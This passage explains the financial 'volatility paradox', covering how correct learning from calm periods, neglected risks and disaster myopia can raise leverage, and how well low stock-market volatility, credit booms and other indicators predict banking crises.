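Adrian and Boyarchenko also compared the leverage of US broker-dealers with the VIX. A 10% rise in the VIX in one quarter was followed by leverage growth about two percentage points lower in the next. Their model predicts a relationship in this direction, but changes in the VIX accounted for only about 5% of the variation in leverage growth.

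## Can a long run without crises mislead someone who learns from it correctly?

A long run without crises can mislead even a careful learner, because people who learn correctly are right on average but not in every case. The experts in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model don't have this problem, because they already know the risk. Real lenders have to estimate the risk from what they have seen, which may be twenty calm years.

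### Why Minsky's story needs people who learn

Guzman and Howitt (2015), in *Learning, Expectations, and the Financial Instability Hypothesis*, asked which assumptions about expectations fit Minsky's claim that calm makes finance fragile. In their model, some shocks to output last and others fade. They imagine a long stretch of high and steady growth and compare three kinds of forecaster:

- **Fully informed:** this forecaster already knows the true probabilities, so the calm changes nothing.
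- **Bayesian:** this forecaster sees only total growth and has to work out how much of each surprise will last. (Bayesian learning means shifting the odds towards whichever possibility better predicted what happened.) During the calm, the forecaster comes to treat most surprises as temporary and revises the forecast less and less.
- **Rule of thumb:** this forecaster corrects the forecast by a fraction of the latest error. The fraction shrinks while errors stay small. After unusually large errors, the forecaster suspects that the economy has changed and goes back to a fixed, larger fraction.

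For example, after 40 calm quarters the rule-of-thumb forecaster corrects a fortieth of each error. If growth is one percentage point below the forecast, the next forecast falls by 0.025 points. In turbulent times the forecaster uses a fixed fraction instead. If that fraction is a fifth, the same error lowers the forecast by 0.2 points, eight times as much.

Both learners come to think that the economy has become more predictable. Guzman and Howitt expect such people to save less for emergencies and borrow more, as Minsky's hypothesis requires, and conclude that the hypothesis cannot work if everyone is fully informed.

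That conclusion is a little too broad. People who know the odds may still borrow more in a calm period if the odds have changed, as in Mendo's model. Guzman and Howitt also do not model the borrowing. And since their calm period combines steady growth with fast growth, some of the extra borrowing would come from people who expect to be richer.

### Twenty calm years

Suppose someone thinks that the yearly risk of a crisis is either 1% or 5% and gives the two equal odds. The expected risk is then 3% a year. If the true risk is 1%, the chance of 20 years without a crisis is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. If it is 5%, the chance is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. After 20 calm years, the odds on 1% have therefore risen from 50% to

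0.82 / (0.82 + 0.36) ≈ 70%

and the expected yearly risk has fallen to 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 5%, or about 2.2%.

This person has reasoned correctly. If 1,000 countries have a yearly crisis risk of 1% and another 1,000 have a risk of 5%, about 818 of the safer countries and 358 of the riskier ones will have had no crisis after 20 years. The average risk across these calm countries is 2.2%, which matches the learner's estimate. But in 358 of them the true risk is still 5%, more than twice what the learner estimates.

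Now suppose the person responds by doubling their exposure, the amount they would lose in a crisis. Their expected loss rises from 3 a year on the old exposure of 100 to about 4.4 on the new exposure of 200, an increase of almost 50%. To keep the expected loss at 3, they could raise exposure by only about 35%. Even if the calm never ended, they could at most triple their exposure without exceeding that loss, because the yearly risk of a crisis is at least 1%.

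Accepting a larger expected loss can still be reasonable if the person also earns twice as much in the calm years. But people who share the losses and not the earnings, such as a bank's lenders or the taxpayers who rescue it, are worse off.

Calm years are also weak evidence about rare events. A learner would need 72 of them to be more than 95% confident that the risk is 1% rather than 5%. A crisis is five times as likely at the higher risk, so a single one cancels out about 39 calm years. If one arrives in year 21, the expected risk rises to about 3.7%, higher than at the start.

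So far the example has assumed that the risk of a crisis doesn't depend on exposure. In practice it often does, and the calm years happened at the old exposure. Take a fund with leverage of 10 whose assets lost 7% in the worst of 20 years. It has a perfect record, but at leverage of 20, where a 5% loss is enough to ruin it, the same 20 years would have included at least one failure. Someone who counts only failures would miss this, while someone who looks at the size of past losses would see it. If many funds raise their leverage together, even the past losses are too reassuring, because fire sales would make the next fall larger. (A clean test record for an AI system raises the same difficulty if people then give the system more freedom.)

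### Correct learning and riskier banks

In *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis* (2015), Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues describe banks that more than double their exposure after a small fall in expected risk, similar to a fall from 3% to 2.2%. The figures here come from an earlier version of their model, in *Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and the Leverage Cycle* (2011).

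Banks in the model choose between two projects. For each unit invested, the safer project returns 1.37 in a good period and 0.78 in a bad one, and the riskier project returns 1.89 or 0.19. The chance of a good period is either about 90% or about 29%, and nobody knows which. Banks and their lenders start out fairly confident in the higher figure, so they put the chance of a good period at 82%. They update correctly, so one good period raises their estimate to 87%, while one bad period would instead lower it to 59%.

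At 82%, the banks put nothing into the riskier project, but at 87% they put 65% of their money into it and borrow almost three times as much. The lenders can see this, yet they lower the interest rate from about 10% to about 9% because they expect borrowers to repay a slightly larger share of each loan. The table shows what happens when a bad period arrives.

| When the bad period comes | Share of debt the banks don't repay | Lenders' loss (each bank starts with capital of 1.5) |
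|---|---|---|
| At the start | 52% | 2.35 |
| After a good period | 64% | 8.02 |
| After another bad period | 24% | 0.93 |

After a good period, the chance of a bad one falls from 18% to 13%, but a bad period costs lenders more than three times as much, so their total expected loss is about two and a half times as large. This supports the strong form of the volatility paradox as a claim about severity, since the good period makes a later crisis worse without making it more likely.

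Good news has such a large effect partly because the two possible probabilities are far apart, so a single period can change people's minds. The effect is also sensitive to small changes in belief. When Bhattacharya and colleagues raised the higher probability by 1%, the share of the riskier project after a good period rose from 65% to 76%. Competition mattered much less. Banks that cared more about beating their rivals switched to the riskier project sooner, but increasing this concern by 1% raised their holdings of it by 0.12%.

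A simple cap on leverage did not reduce defaults in the model. Banks that could borrow less cut back on the safer project and kept the riskier one.

### Learning from a short history

People have even less to learn from when the financial system has just changed. In *Financial Innovation, the Discovery of Risk, and the U.S. Credit Crisis*, Boz and Mendoza (2010) modelled American households that borrow against land. Before 1997 the households can borrow up to 64% of its value. New mortgage securities and looser regulation then raise the limit to 93%. The households know that the limit could drop back to 64%, but they have no record of how often that happens. They start with a guess about how long easy credit lasts, and raise it every quarter that the limit stays high.

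Boz and Mendoza set the true risk of a switch from easy to tight credit at 3.6% a quarter, so that easy credit lasts seven years on average, like past credit booms in rich countries. In their main experiment it lasts ten years, from 1997 through 2006. The chance of a run that long is about one in four, so the households have not been unusually lucky. By the end, their updating rule gives them an estimate of less than 1% a quarter. They have also learned nothing about how long tight credit would last, because they can learn that only by living through it.

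The table compares versions of the model with what happened in the United States. It gives changes from the end of 1996 to the end of 2006, in percentage points of GDP.

| | Households know the true risk | Households learn, lenders value land at a fixed price | Households learn, lenders value land at its market price | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net household debt | +8.3 | +8.7 | +24.6 | +35.5 |
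| Value of residential land | −2.5 | +30.7 | +14.7 | +28.0 |

With market prices, the model accounts for 69% of the rise in debt and 53% of the rise in land values. But learning alone adds almost nothing to debt (first two columns). Debt grows much more only when optimism raises the price of land and households can borrow against the higher price.

The crash in the model is less convincing. Land values fall by about the right amount by the end of 2008, but household debt falls by 28 percentage points of GDP, compared with about 2 in reality. The boom also depends on what households believed in 1997. Boz and Mendoza chose a starting belief that matched the extra return on mortgage securities early that year, and with that belief, households become nearly certain that easy credit will last after only a few good quarters. If households had instead started by treating every possible chance of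 it ending as equally likely, they would still have put that chance at about 2.4% a quarter after ten good years, much closer to the truth.

Borrowing can also rise in good years without anyone becoming more confident. In a model by Datta and Sethi (2023), lenders differ in optimism. When borrowers repay, wealth shifts towards the optimists, so total borrowing rises and the interest rate falls. To an outsider, this would look as if everyone had learned from the calm. The process doesn't reliably reward accuracy, because wealth ends up with people whose beliefs are systematically wrong.

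### Neglected risks

However long the calm lasts, the correct learner in the 20-year example never puts the risk below 1%. Real investors may do worse. *Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) describes investors who give too much weight to whichever outcome the latest news has made more likely. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who called it representativeness.

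Suppose an investor starts with a 30% chance that a security will pay badly, and then hears two pieces of good news. With the updating rule in the paper, the correct probability falls to 0.3 / (1 + 2), or 10%. The biased investor also multiplies the weight on the bad outcome by a number δ, between 0 and 1:

biased probability = 0.3δ / (2.7 + 0.3δ)

If δ is 1, the investor learns correctly. If δ is 0.1, the investor puts the chance of a bad outcome at about 1%, although the true chance is 10%. If δ is 0, the investor forgets the bad outcome completely. Investors can therefore neglect a risk that isn't remote.

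The same habit makes investors react slowly to bad news and then overreact. If δ is close to zero, this investor remains sure of a good outcome as long as later news has fewer than one bad item for every nine good ones. Slightly more bad news than that makes the investor sure of a bad outcome. Gennaioli and colleagues think this may explain why investors shrugged off the collapse of Bear Stearns in March 2008 but panicked when Lehman Brothers failed that September. The idea fits those events well, but the researchers did not estimate δ from data, and the switch is this abrupt only when δ is almost zero.

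Neglect can also lead banks to sell too many "safe" securities, as the same three economists argued in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012). Suppose a pool of loans will pay 80 in a downturn and 50 in a severe recession. A bank that remembers a severe recession is possible can sell riskless claims worth 50. If the bank and its customers both forget this, the bank can sell claims worth 80. When news reminds investors of the risk, they realize that the pool may not cover 30 of the 80, and they rush to sell. Prices can crash this way even if nobody has borrowed to buy the securities.

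One of their historical examples dates from well before 2008. In the 1980s, investment banks packaged mortgages into securities that were supposed to be almost as safe as government bonds. The main danger was early repayment by homeowners, so the banks designed the securities to withstand as much of it as had occurred in the past. When the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in the early 1990s, homeowners refinanced in record numbers, and even the best-protected securities lost much of their value.

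### Disaster myopia

Banks may also lose sight of a danger simply because it hasn't happened for a long time, a tendency known as disaster myopia. In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986), Guttentag and Herring argued that the financial system tends to become more vulnerable during long periods without a major shock, and that international banks tend to take on too much risk of insolvency.

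A Business Standard explanation of the hypothesis describes two mental shortcuts behind it. The first is to judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, which works quite well for common events but badly for rare ones. The second is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, which saves busy managers' attention.

A threshold could change the 20-year example a lot. Suppose a bank's managers learn correctly but ignore any yearly risk below 2%. After 26 calm years, the expected risk is still just above 2%, so they plan for a crisis. One more calm year takes it just below 2%, and they stop planning. The evidence has hardly changed, but the bank may now take on far more exposure.

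Richard Herring, quoted in a Knowledge at Wharton article, says property loans often cause few problems for years, so lenders come to feel that they can charge less for risk without taking more of it.

Regulators may be no better at seeing the danger. *Lending Booms, Smart Bankers, and Financial Crises* (Thakor 2015) proposes that a long profitable period leads banks, their investors and their regulators to credit skill too much and luck too little. If they all make this mistake, a bank that takes larger risks meets little resistance.

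It is hard to tell from a boom alone whether lenders were biased or had learned correctly and been unlucky. Their forecasts are a better test, because a correct learner's errors should show no pattern the learner could have spotted at the time. *Imperfect Expectations in Loan Loss Forecasts* (Bhojraj, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) uses confidential supervisory data and finds that banks' loan loss forecasts overreact to current conditions. *Expectations and Credit Slumps* (Falato and Xiao, 2022) also finds that banks rely too much on the recent past, and that their lending follows their beliefs, especially at large banks.

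These findings support the idea that bankers extrapolate too much, but they are not direct evidence of disaster myopia, because a bank can overreact to this year's conditions without having forgotten a crisis thirty years ago. Falato and Xiao were also trying to explain why American banks lent so little after 2008, when the bias would have made them too pessimistic.

### Rare events in experiments

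Psychologists have studied the same problem with simple gambles. Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues (2004) had one group of students read a description of each gamble, while another group learned about it by drawing sample outcomes for as long as they liked. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled it.

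Many of the students may have drawn a sensible conclusion from a sample that was too small. They typically drew only about 15 outcomes, split between the two options. With seven or eight draws from the gamble, the chance of never seeing the loss of 32 is a little under half. Their choices therefore may not mean that people give too little weight to rare events when they learn from experience.

Later work largely supports this more charitable reading. Tim Rakow and two colleagues (2008) gave some people written descriptions of the exact frequencies others had seen while sampling, and the difference between the groups largely disappeared. Dirk Wulff and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the biggest cause of the difference, but that some of it remained even when people's samples were accurate. The bias is probably real,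 but smaller than the original experiment suggested.

Small samples are a more serious problem in finance than in these experiments. The students could have kept drawing with almost no effort, but a bank has to wait decades to observe more crises.

### Investors' lifetime experience

Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found signs of learning from experience outside the laboratory. In *Depression Babies* (2011), they used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 to compare people of different ages in the same year, adjusting for factors such as income and wealth. People who had lived through poor stock-market returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Recent returns had the most influence, but returns from decades earlier still had an effect.

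All these households could have looked up the same historical returns, so date of birth should have made little difference to anyone who learned from them correctly. Miguel Ampudia and Michael Ehrmann later found a similar pattern among households in the euro area. The effect of experience is still hard to separate from other differences between generations, which also grew up with different schooling, pensions and ways to buy shares.

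Malmendier and Nagel measured average returns, so their results are more about good times than calm ones. They would count someone who had lived through a steep but very volatile rise in share prices as having had a good experience. Chernenko and colleagues' study of fund managers is closer to the volatility paradox, because it compared managers by whether they had worked through a crisis.

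## Do banking crises follow periods of low volatility?

Banking crises have been somewhat more common after several years in which a country's stock market was calmer than usual. The main evidence is *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018), which compared stock-market volatility with the dates of 259 banking crises. The link is modest, does not appear in every period, and does not show whether the calm caused the crises.

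### Two centuries of share prices

A typical rich country has a banking crisis about once every 37 years, so a few decades of data from one country include too few crises to show a pattern. Danielsson and colleagues used inflation-adjusted monthly share prices from 60 countries. The data for the United States and Britain start in 1800, but those for many countries start only after the First World War, and the average country has 62 years of data. The crisis dates come from a database by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff.

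For each country and year, the three economists calculated the standard deviation of the twelve monthly returns ending in June. The six-month gap before the next year makes the figure less likely to reflect the first signs of a crisis.

They then had to decide which years were calm. In the United States, normal volatility was about 7% in the 1890s, 27% between the wars and 8% in the 1960s, so a year with volatility of 15% would have been alarming in 1895 and restful in 1935. They therefore compared each year with a trend, a smooth line that follows volatility as it changes over decades. The trend τ is the line that minimizes

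Σ (σ<sub>t</sub> − τ<sub>t</sub>)² + λ Σ [(τ<sub>t+1</sub> − τ<sub>t</sub>) − (τ<sub>t</sub> − τ<sub>t−1</sub>)]²

where σ<sub>t</sub> is volatility in year t. The first sum is small if the line stays close to actual volatility, and the second is small if the line hardly bends. A larger λ gives a smoother line, and they set it to 5,000. They also recalculated the line every year from past data alone, because people at the time could not have known what would happen next.

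If the trend is 20%, a year with actual volatility of 17% has three percentage points of low volatility and no high volatility, while a year at 22% has two points of high volatility and no low volatility. The economists averaged each measure over the previous five years and estimated how each average affects the probability that a crisis starts. They adjusted for income, inflation, public debt, political institutions, recent crises, region and decade.

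### What came before the crises

Banking crises are more common after volatile years, but this relationship disappears after the adjustments, mainly those for inflation and public debt. This supports the weak form of the volatility paradox, because a regulator who already knows a country's inflation and debt learns little more about crisis risk from the level of volatility. The adjusted estimate is imprecise, so a modest relationship in either direction could still exist.

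Volatility below its trend did predict crises, even after the adjustments. The table shows how much the yearly probability of a crisis rises when average volatility is one percentage point further below trend.

| Years in the average | Rise in yearly crisis probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.84 |

Danielsson and colleagues describe these as the effects of a 1% fall, but they mean one percentage point. Crises start in about 3% of years, so five years at one point below trend would raise the probability to about 4%. They do not state whether volatility in this calculation is monthly or yearly. If it is monthly, yearly volatility would have to be about 3.5 points below trend, rather than one, to produce the same rise in risk.

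They conclude that calm is most dangerous when it lasts about five years. However, five years of volatility one point below trend raises the risk of a crisis only about 1.6 times as much as one year does. The table therefore does not show that the fifth calm year adds more danger than the first.

The effect is no longer statistically significant when the average covers eleven years. The three economists suggest that after so long, people regard the calm as normal and stop taking extra risk. Markets eleven years ago may also have little bearing on banks today. The trend also falls during a long calm, so a country that stays very calm for decades can eventually have no low volatility by this measure. The study is therefore not a good test of Minsky's idea that borrowers become steadily more fragile as a calm continues.

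Volatility above its trend had an estimated effect of 0.66 points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is so imprecise that high and low volatility could have effects of the same size. In emerging economies, unusually high volatility did predict banking crises. In a 2016 post for the LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, the same economists reported that both high and low volatility predicted stock-market crises, and that high volatility did so up to two or three years ahead.

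### Accuracy and false alarms

To measure how well low volatility works as a warning, Danielsson and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen year in which a crisis started than to a randomly chosen year in which none did. A coin toss would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. Low volatility scored 76%, with a margin of error of about four points.

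Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor had earlier found a score of 72% for credit growth. On their sample and with their crisis dates, low volatility scored 80%, and the two together scored 85%. The models behind these scores differ, so the eight-point advantage may not mean much, but the gain from combining the two measures suggests that low volatility contains some information that credit growth does not.

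The 76% may come partly from the adjustments for region and decade, not only from low volatility. This matters because crises cluster in certain decades, and nobody knows in advance which ones. When the economists removed these adjustments from their main model, low volatility still predicted crises, but a standard measure of the model's fit fell from about 0.11 to 0.03. They also forecast crises for each year after 1980 using only earlier data, and low volatility had some predictive power there too.

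Even a fairly accurate warning will usually be a false alarm, because crises are rare. Suppose crises start in 3% of years, and a signal catches 70% of them but also goes off in 30% of the other years. This is about as accurate as a score of 76% would suggest. In 1,000 country-years, the results would be:

| | Crisis starts | No crisis starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 21 | 291 | 312 |
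| No warning | 9 | 679 | 688 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 21 of the 312 warnings, or about 7%, are right. A warning is still informative, since the risk of a crisis is then more than twice its usual level and about five times the risk in years without a warning. But a regulator who restricted lending after every warning would do so in almost a third of all years. For half of the warnings to be right, the signal would have to go off in no more than about 2% of the years without a crisis.

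More sophisticated methods have the same problem. *Do International Reserve Holdings Still Predict Economic Crises?* (Giannakis, Gogas and colleagues, 2025) tested eight machine-learning methods on a broader set of economic crises. The best one caught 149 of 184 crises, or 81%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of crises caught and the share of non-crisis years correctly classified, was 72.9%. If both figures come from the same test, the model raised false alarms in about 35% of the years without a crisis. If crises occurred in 3% of years, about 7% of its warnings would be correct, a share similar to those in the table.

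A review of 47 studies, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Economic Crisis Prediction and Early Warning* (2026), concludes that traditional warning systems have had limited accuracy on data not used to build them. Many of those systems rely on logistic regression, the method used for the low-volatility results.

Many indicators treat rising volatility as a warning of a crisis. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises*, object that volatility usually jumps because a crisis has already begun, so the warning comes too late to prevent it. They add that it is easy in hindsight to find some measure that would have predicted 2008. Both points are good reasons to look for earlier signals, but they do not reduce the false alarms from low volatility.

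### Does the result depend on the definitions?

Nobody recorded what investors in 1920 considered normal volatility, so the choice of trend is partly a guess. The table shows how much the odds of a crisis rise, under several definitions, for each point that volatility falls below its trend, calculated from the coefficients in Danielsson and colleagues' paper.

| Definition | Rise in the odds of a crisis |
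|---|---|
| Main version | 36% |
| Average of the past ten years instead of the trend | 35% |
| More flexible trend (λ = 100) | 45% |
| Volatility from January to December | 23% |
| Trend from James Hamilton's method | 3% |

Hamilton, an economist who has criticized the usual trend, recommends predicting each year from the years just before it. After a few quiet years his method predicts another, so only a surprising fall in volatility counts as calm. The effect is still statistically significant, but less than a tenth of its size in the main version. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer describe the differences between their tests as small, which is fair for the other definitions but not for this one. In *The impact of risk cycles on business cycles* (2022), they defend their original choice because it gives a smoother trend. That is reasonable if people's idea of normal changes slowly, but the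 size of the effect then depends on an assumption about psychology.

The choice of crisis dates seems to matter less. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) compares three lists of crises since 1950 and finds that a crisis began in 2.6% to 4.0% of country-years, depending on the list. Reinhart and Rogoff's list includes a British crisis in 1995, when one trader's losses ruined Barings Bank, but the other two do not. Including minor events like this probably makes a real link between low volatility and crises harder to see. When Danielsson and colleagues merged several lists, their result hardly changed.

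They found no significant link between volatility and crises in a smaller sample of 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006, using either of two lists of crises. They attribute this to the small number of crises, and the link does appear for the same countries over the full two centuries. But these countries have large stock markets, where one would expect the link to be strongest. The sample also covers most of the Great Moderation and ends just before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which made the volatility paradox famous.

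### When the link is weak

Low volatility and banking crises were not significantly linked before 1914 either. Stock markets were small, only the wealthiest people owned shares, and most banks were partnerships whose owners could lose their own fortunes. Crises often had more to do with harvests and commodity prices. Share prices may therefore have been a poor measure of the risk that bankers thought they were taking.

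The Bretton Woods era, from the late 1940s to the early 1970s, is an exception. Most rich countries had fixed exchange rates, strict bank regulation and limits on moving money across borders. Volatility was low, and there were almost no banking crises. The economists reported in the LSE post that the link between volatility and crises weakened significantly in these years, which they attributed to the regulations. Any link is hard to estimate from so few crises, but the period does show that a long calm does not always end in a banking crisis. One explanation is that calm is dangerous mainly when banks are free to respond by taking more risk, which fits the models in which a fixed limit on leverage prevents the cycle.

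The pattern is also uneven across the crises themselves. Danielsson and colleagues grouped them into 48 episodes, counting the many national crises of 2007–09, for example, as one. Volatility in the five years before an episode averaged 0.53 points below trend, but it was below trend before only 27 of the 48.

The average also depends on six episodes in Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico and Peru between 1989 and 2001, when volatility was three to eight points below trend. The average for the other 42 is about 0.18 points above trend. Argentina and Peru had recently been through hyperinflation, which probably pushed the trend so high that even fairly turbulent years fell below it. The statistical test is also borderline, because the reported p-value of 0.048 matches a one-sided test for unusually low volatility, and a two-sided test would give about 0.10.

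Volatility was above trend before the Japanese and Scandinavian banking crises of the early 1990s, and anyone who expects a quiet stock market before a banking crisis will often be wrong. These exceptions do not refute the main result, which compares the years before crises with all other years and adjusts for many differences between them.

### Did calm lead to more borrowing?

The strong form needs evidence that people borrow more when markets are calm, as models with risk limits predict. Danielsson and colleagues looked at credit to households and businesses in 37 countries since the 1960s, and at the leverage of banks and other financial firms in 31 countries since the 1980s. After five calm years, both credit and leverage tended to be unusually high. Leverage was higher even after adjusting for the amount of credit, so increased borrowing across the economy did not fully explain it.

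The evidence on credit is much stronger than the evidence on leverage, which rests on only 118 observations, about four per country. Leverage may also have risen after unusually volatile years. The estimate for those years was only weakly significant, but it was not clearly smaller than the estimate for calm years. If leverage rises after both, a theory in which low risk encourages borrowing explains only the rise after calm years.

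The tests on recent decades also show no sign that low volatility predicts crises less well after adjusting for credit, as it should if calm caused crises mainly by increasing total credit. One extra point of low volatility raised the odds of a crisis by about 62% with an adjustment for interest rates and by about 67% with an adjustment for credit. The small increase is not meaningful, because the samples are not identical.

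Calm may change the quality of loans more than the quantity. A bank can make riskier loans without making more of them, and the credit figures would not show the added risk. Or something else, such as deregulation, may both steady markets and weaken banks.

### Credit booms before crises

The evidence that heavy borrowing leads to crises is stronger than the evidence that calm leads to heavy borrowing. Greenwood and colleagues studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and found, like Schularick and Taylor, that crises are more common after rapid credit growth. But credit growth alone was a fairly weak predictor. A large increase (one standard deviation over three years) raised the probability of a crisis in the next three years by about five percentage points.

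The prediction improved a lot when they combined credit with asset prices. They placed a country in the "red zone" if its credit growth over three years was in the top fifth of the sample and its asset-price growth was in the top third. They used share prices for businesses and house prices for households. The table shows how often a crisis began within the next three years.

| Growth over the previous three years | Business credit and share prices | Household credit and house prices |
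|---|---|---|
| Middling credit, middling prices | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Middling credit, strong prices | 11.1% | 1.4% |
| Fast credit, weak prices | 19.3% | 28.3% |
| Fast credit, strong prices (red zone) | 45.3% | 36.8% |

Very few crises followed strong house prices when households were not borrowing heavily to buy. In the red zone, where house prices were strong and households were borrowing heavily, the probability of a crisis was around 40%. Most of these crises took more than a year to begin, which would give a regulator time to act. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006.

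Most red-zone warnings are not followed by a crisis within three years. A crisis followed within one year 13% or 14% of the time, compared with 7% for the hypothetical signal above. Only 64% of crises came within three years of a red zone for either businesses or households. Greenwood and colleagues nevertheless conclude that regulators should ignore the warnings only if false alarms are extremely harmful compared with missed crises. They set their thresholds with data from the whole period, which a regulator in 1980 would not have had, but thresholds based only on past data gave similar results.

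A red zone is a period of rapid growth, not necessarily of low volatility. Japan was in the red zone for both businesses and households in 1988, and Sweden was in the business red zone from 1987 to 1989. Both had crises a few years later, though their stock markets had not been unusually calm. These cases support Minsky's account of borrowing in good times, but not the use of low volatility to measure good times.

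Investors do not seem to recognize the danger during a credit boom. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong found that rapid growth in bank lending makes a crash in bank shares more likely, yet shareholders do not demand a higher return for the extra risk. The effect was strongest when dividends were low relative to share prices, which usually means investors are optimistic. Arvind Krishnamurthy and Tyler Muir found that credit spreads tend to be unusually narrow before crises. Lenders charge unusually little for risk when they should probably charge more, and they made this mistake with subprime mortgages before 2007.

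The kind of bank doing the lending also matters. *The Riskiness of Credit Origins and Downside Risks to Economic Activity* (2024) covers 3,071 banks in 42 countries from 1990 to 2019. When credit grows quickly, a larger share of the growth comes from banks with thin equity or unstable profits. These banks lend more to risky borrowers and suffer larger losses later. The worst outcomes for economic growth over the next two years are then worse than total credit would suggest. Anglo Irish Bank, for example, grew faster than any other large Irish bank before the crisis and was later nationalized. This gives some support to the idea that loan quality worsens in good times, although the study examines credit booms, not periods of low volatility.

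### Calm and economic growth

Calm periods also have benefits. In their 2022 study, Danielsson and colleagues looked at economic growth in 73 countries since 1900, using a measure of how confident people would be that risk is low. The measure starts at zero and rises with each year in which volatility is below trend:

new value = 0.92 × old value + 0.08

It reaches 0.08 after one calm year, 0.34 after five and 0.57 after ten, so each additional year adds less than the one before. A single year above trend returns it to zero, a much more abrupt change than a careful learner would make after decades of calm.

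When this measure rose, economic growth increased that year and the next, then fell back in the third. Global calm had about twice the effect of domestic calm. A typical (one standard deviation) rise in the global measure added about 0.7% to output over the cycle, including the reversal. More persistent turbulence reduced growth.

During a credit boom, defined as credit growth in the top tenth of the sample, the reversal was about three times as large and lasted longer, and the same rise in global calm reduced output by 0.65% overall. Investment, flows of money between countries and the share of risky bonds also rose at first and fell two to four years later. So calm seems to help economies on average but harm those that are already borrowing too much.

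Very long periods of global calm also reduced growth overall. This is hard to reconcile with the crisis study, where the effect of calm faded after about ten years, supposedly because people had got used to it. The two studies measure calm differently and predict different outcomes, so both results could be right, but the explanation for the fading effect looks less convincing.

In their research on growth, Danielsson and colleagues tried harder to separate cause from correlation. In one test, they used events such as natural disasters and sudden changes in market liquidity to predict perceived risk, then checked whether the predicted part of that risk was related to growth. They found the same boom and reversal. The test relies on the assumption that these events affect growth only through perceived risk. But an earthquake can also destroy factories, and a shortage of liquidity can stop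 a healthy firm from borrowing.

In *Financial Volatility and Economic Growth, 1870–2016*, an earlier version of the work, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2020) used a different test. Volatility in a few large countries strongly affects the global average, so they used changes specific to those countries as a source of variation that growth elsewhere was unlikely to have caused. The pattern held again, and it was strongest after the end of Bretton Woods. This test deals fairly well with the worry that growth causes calm, but less well with the possibility that a change in a large country affects its trading partners directly. Neither test examined banking crises. The argument that calm helps cause them still depends on calm coming first and on how well the adjustments remove other explanations.

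## What can be watched when volatility is low?

Volatility often jumps only once a crisis has begun, so regulators need other warnings. In calm markets they can look at how much people have borrowed, how soon lenders could demand the money back, and how large a loss the borrowers could survive. These measures track the sources of danger more directly than prices do, but the data often arrive late and miss some of the riskiest borrowers.

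### Why recent prices reassure

In August 2017 the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a part of the US Treasury that looks for threats to the financial system, published *The Volatility Paradox: Tranquil Markets May Harbor Hidden Risks*. The paper marks the calmest moments since 1928 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The last column adds what happened next.

| Date | Volatility over 90 days, as a yearly figure | US banking crisis within two years? |
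|---|---|---|
| April 1964 | 4.0% | No |
| May 1995 | 6.5% | No |
| January 2007 | 7.1% | Yes |
| May 2017 | 6.5% | No |

Four cases are too few to estimate how often crises follow calm periods. But an observer in January 2007 would have found two similar earlier lows in volatility, neither of which was followed by a crisis.

Between August and November 2008, share prices were often far more volatile than the VIX had implied 30 days earlier. This happened even though the VIX is calculated from option prices, which should make it a better guide than past share prices. It covers only the next month, and the investors whose expectations it reflects may be the ones taking too much risk.

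VaR has a similar problem. From 2010 to early 2017, the VaR of the largest US banks' trading books fell sharply, while the value of those books hardly changed. The banks may have moved into safer positions, or the same positions may have looked safer because prices were calm. The OFR did not have the data to tell which explanation was right.

### Credit, leverage and short-term funding

Federal Reserve staff assess a broader set of vulnerabilities every quarter. According to its *Financial Stability*, these include stretched asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage at financial firms, and the risk that those firms lose their funding.

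The best-known measure of borrowing is the credit-to-GDP gap. Economists divide total credit to households and businesses by GDP and subtract the long-run trend of that ratio. If credit is 170% of GDP and the trend is 160%, the gap is 10 percentage points. A country may be able to carry a lot of debt built up over decades, but a sudden rise suggests lenders have become careless.

Rapid credit growth tends to come before banking crises, as Greenwood and colleagues found, and it helps to know who is borrowing. In research published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, Iñaki Aldasoro, Claudio Borio and Mathias Drehmann found that household debt and international debt are useful early warnings of banking distress, especially in combination with property prices (summarized in BIS 2018).

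The credit gap is less reliable in real time, because estimates of the trend change as new data arrive. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the US credit gap were as large as the gap itself. A big boom also pulls the trend upwards, so the gap can stay negative for years after a crash, even after borrowing starts to grow again.

Leverage shows how fragile a firm is, but regulators cannot always see all of it, as with the banks' structured investment vehicles before 2008. The OFR compared margin debt, the money investors borrow from brokers to buy shares, with the value of the stock market. The ratio rose from 2002 to 2007, as expected in a calm market, but it leaves out borrowing through derivatives.

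Leverage data also arrive with a delay, whereas anyone can check the VIX within seconds. The hedge-fund figures in *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's May 2026 report, ended in September 2025.

Reliance on short-term funding shows how quickly a firm might have to sell assets. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had few bad loans when it suffered a run in September 2007. But less than a quarter of its funding came from ordinary depositors, and the markets that supplied most of the rest had stopped lending.

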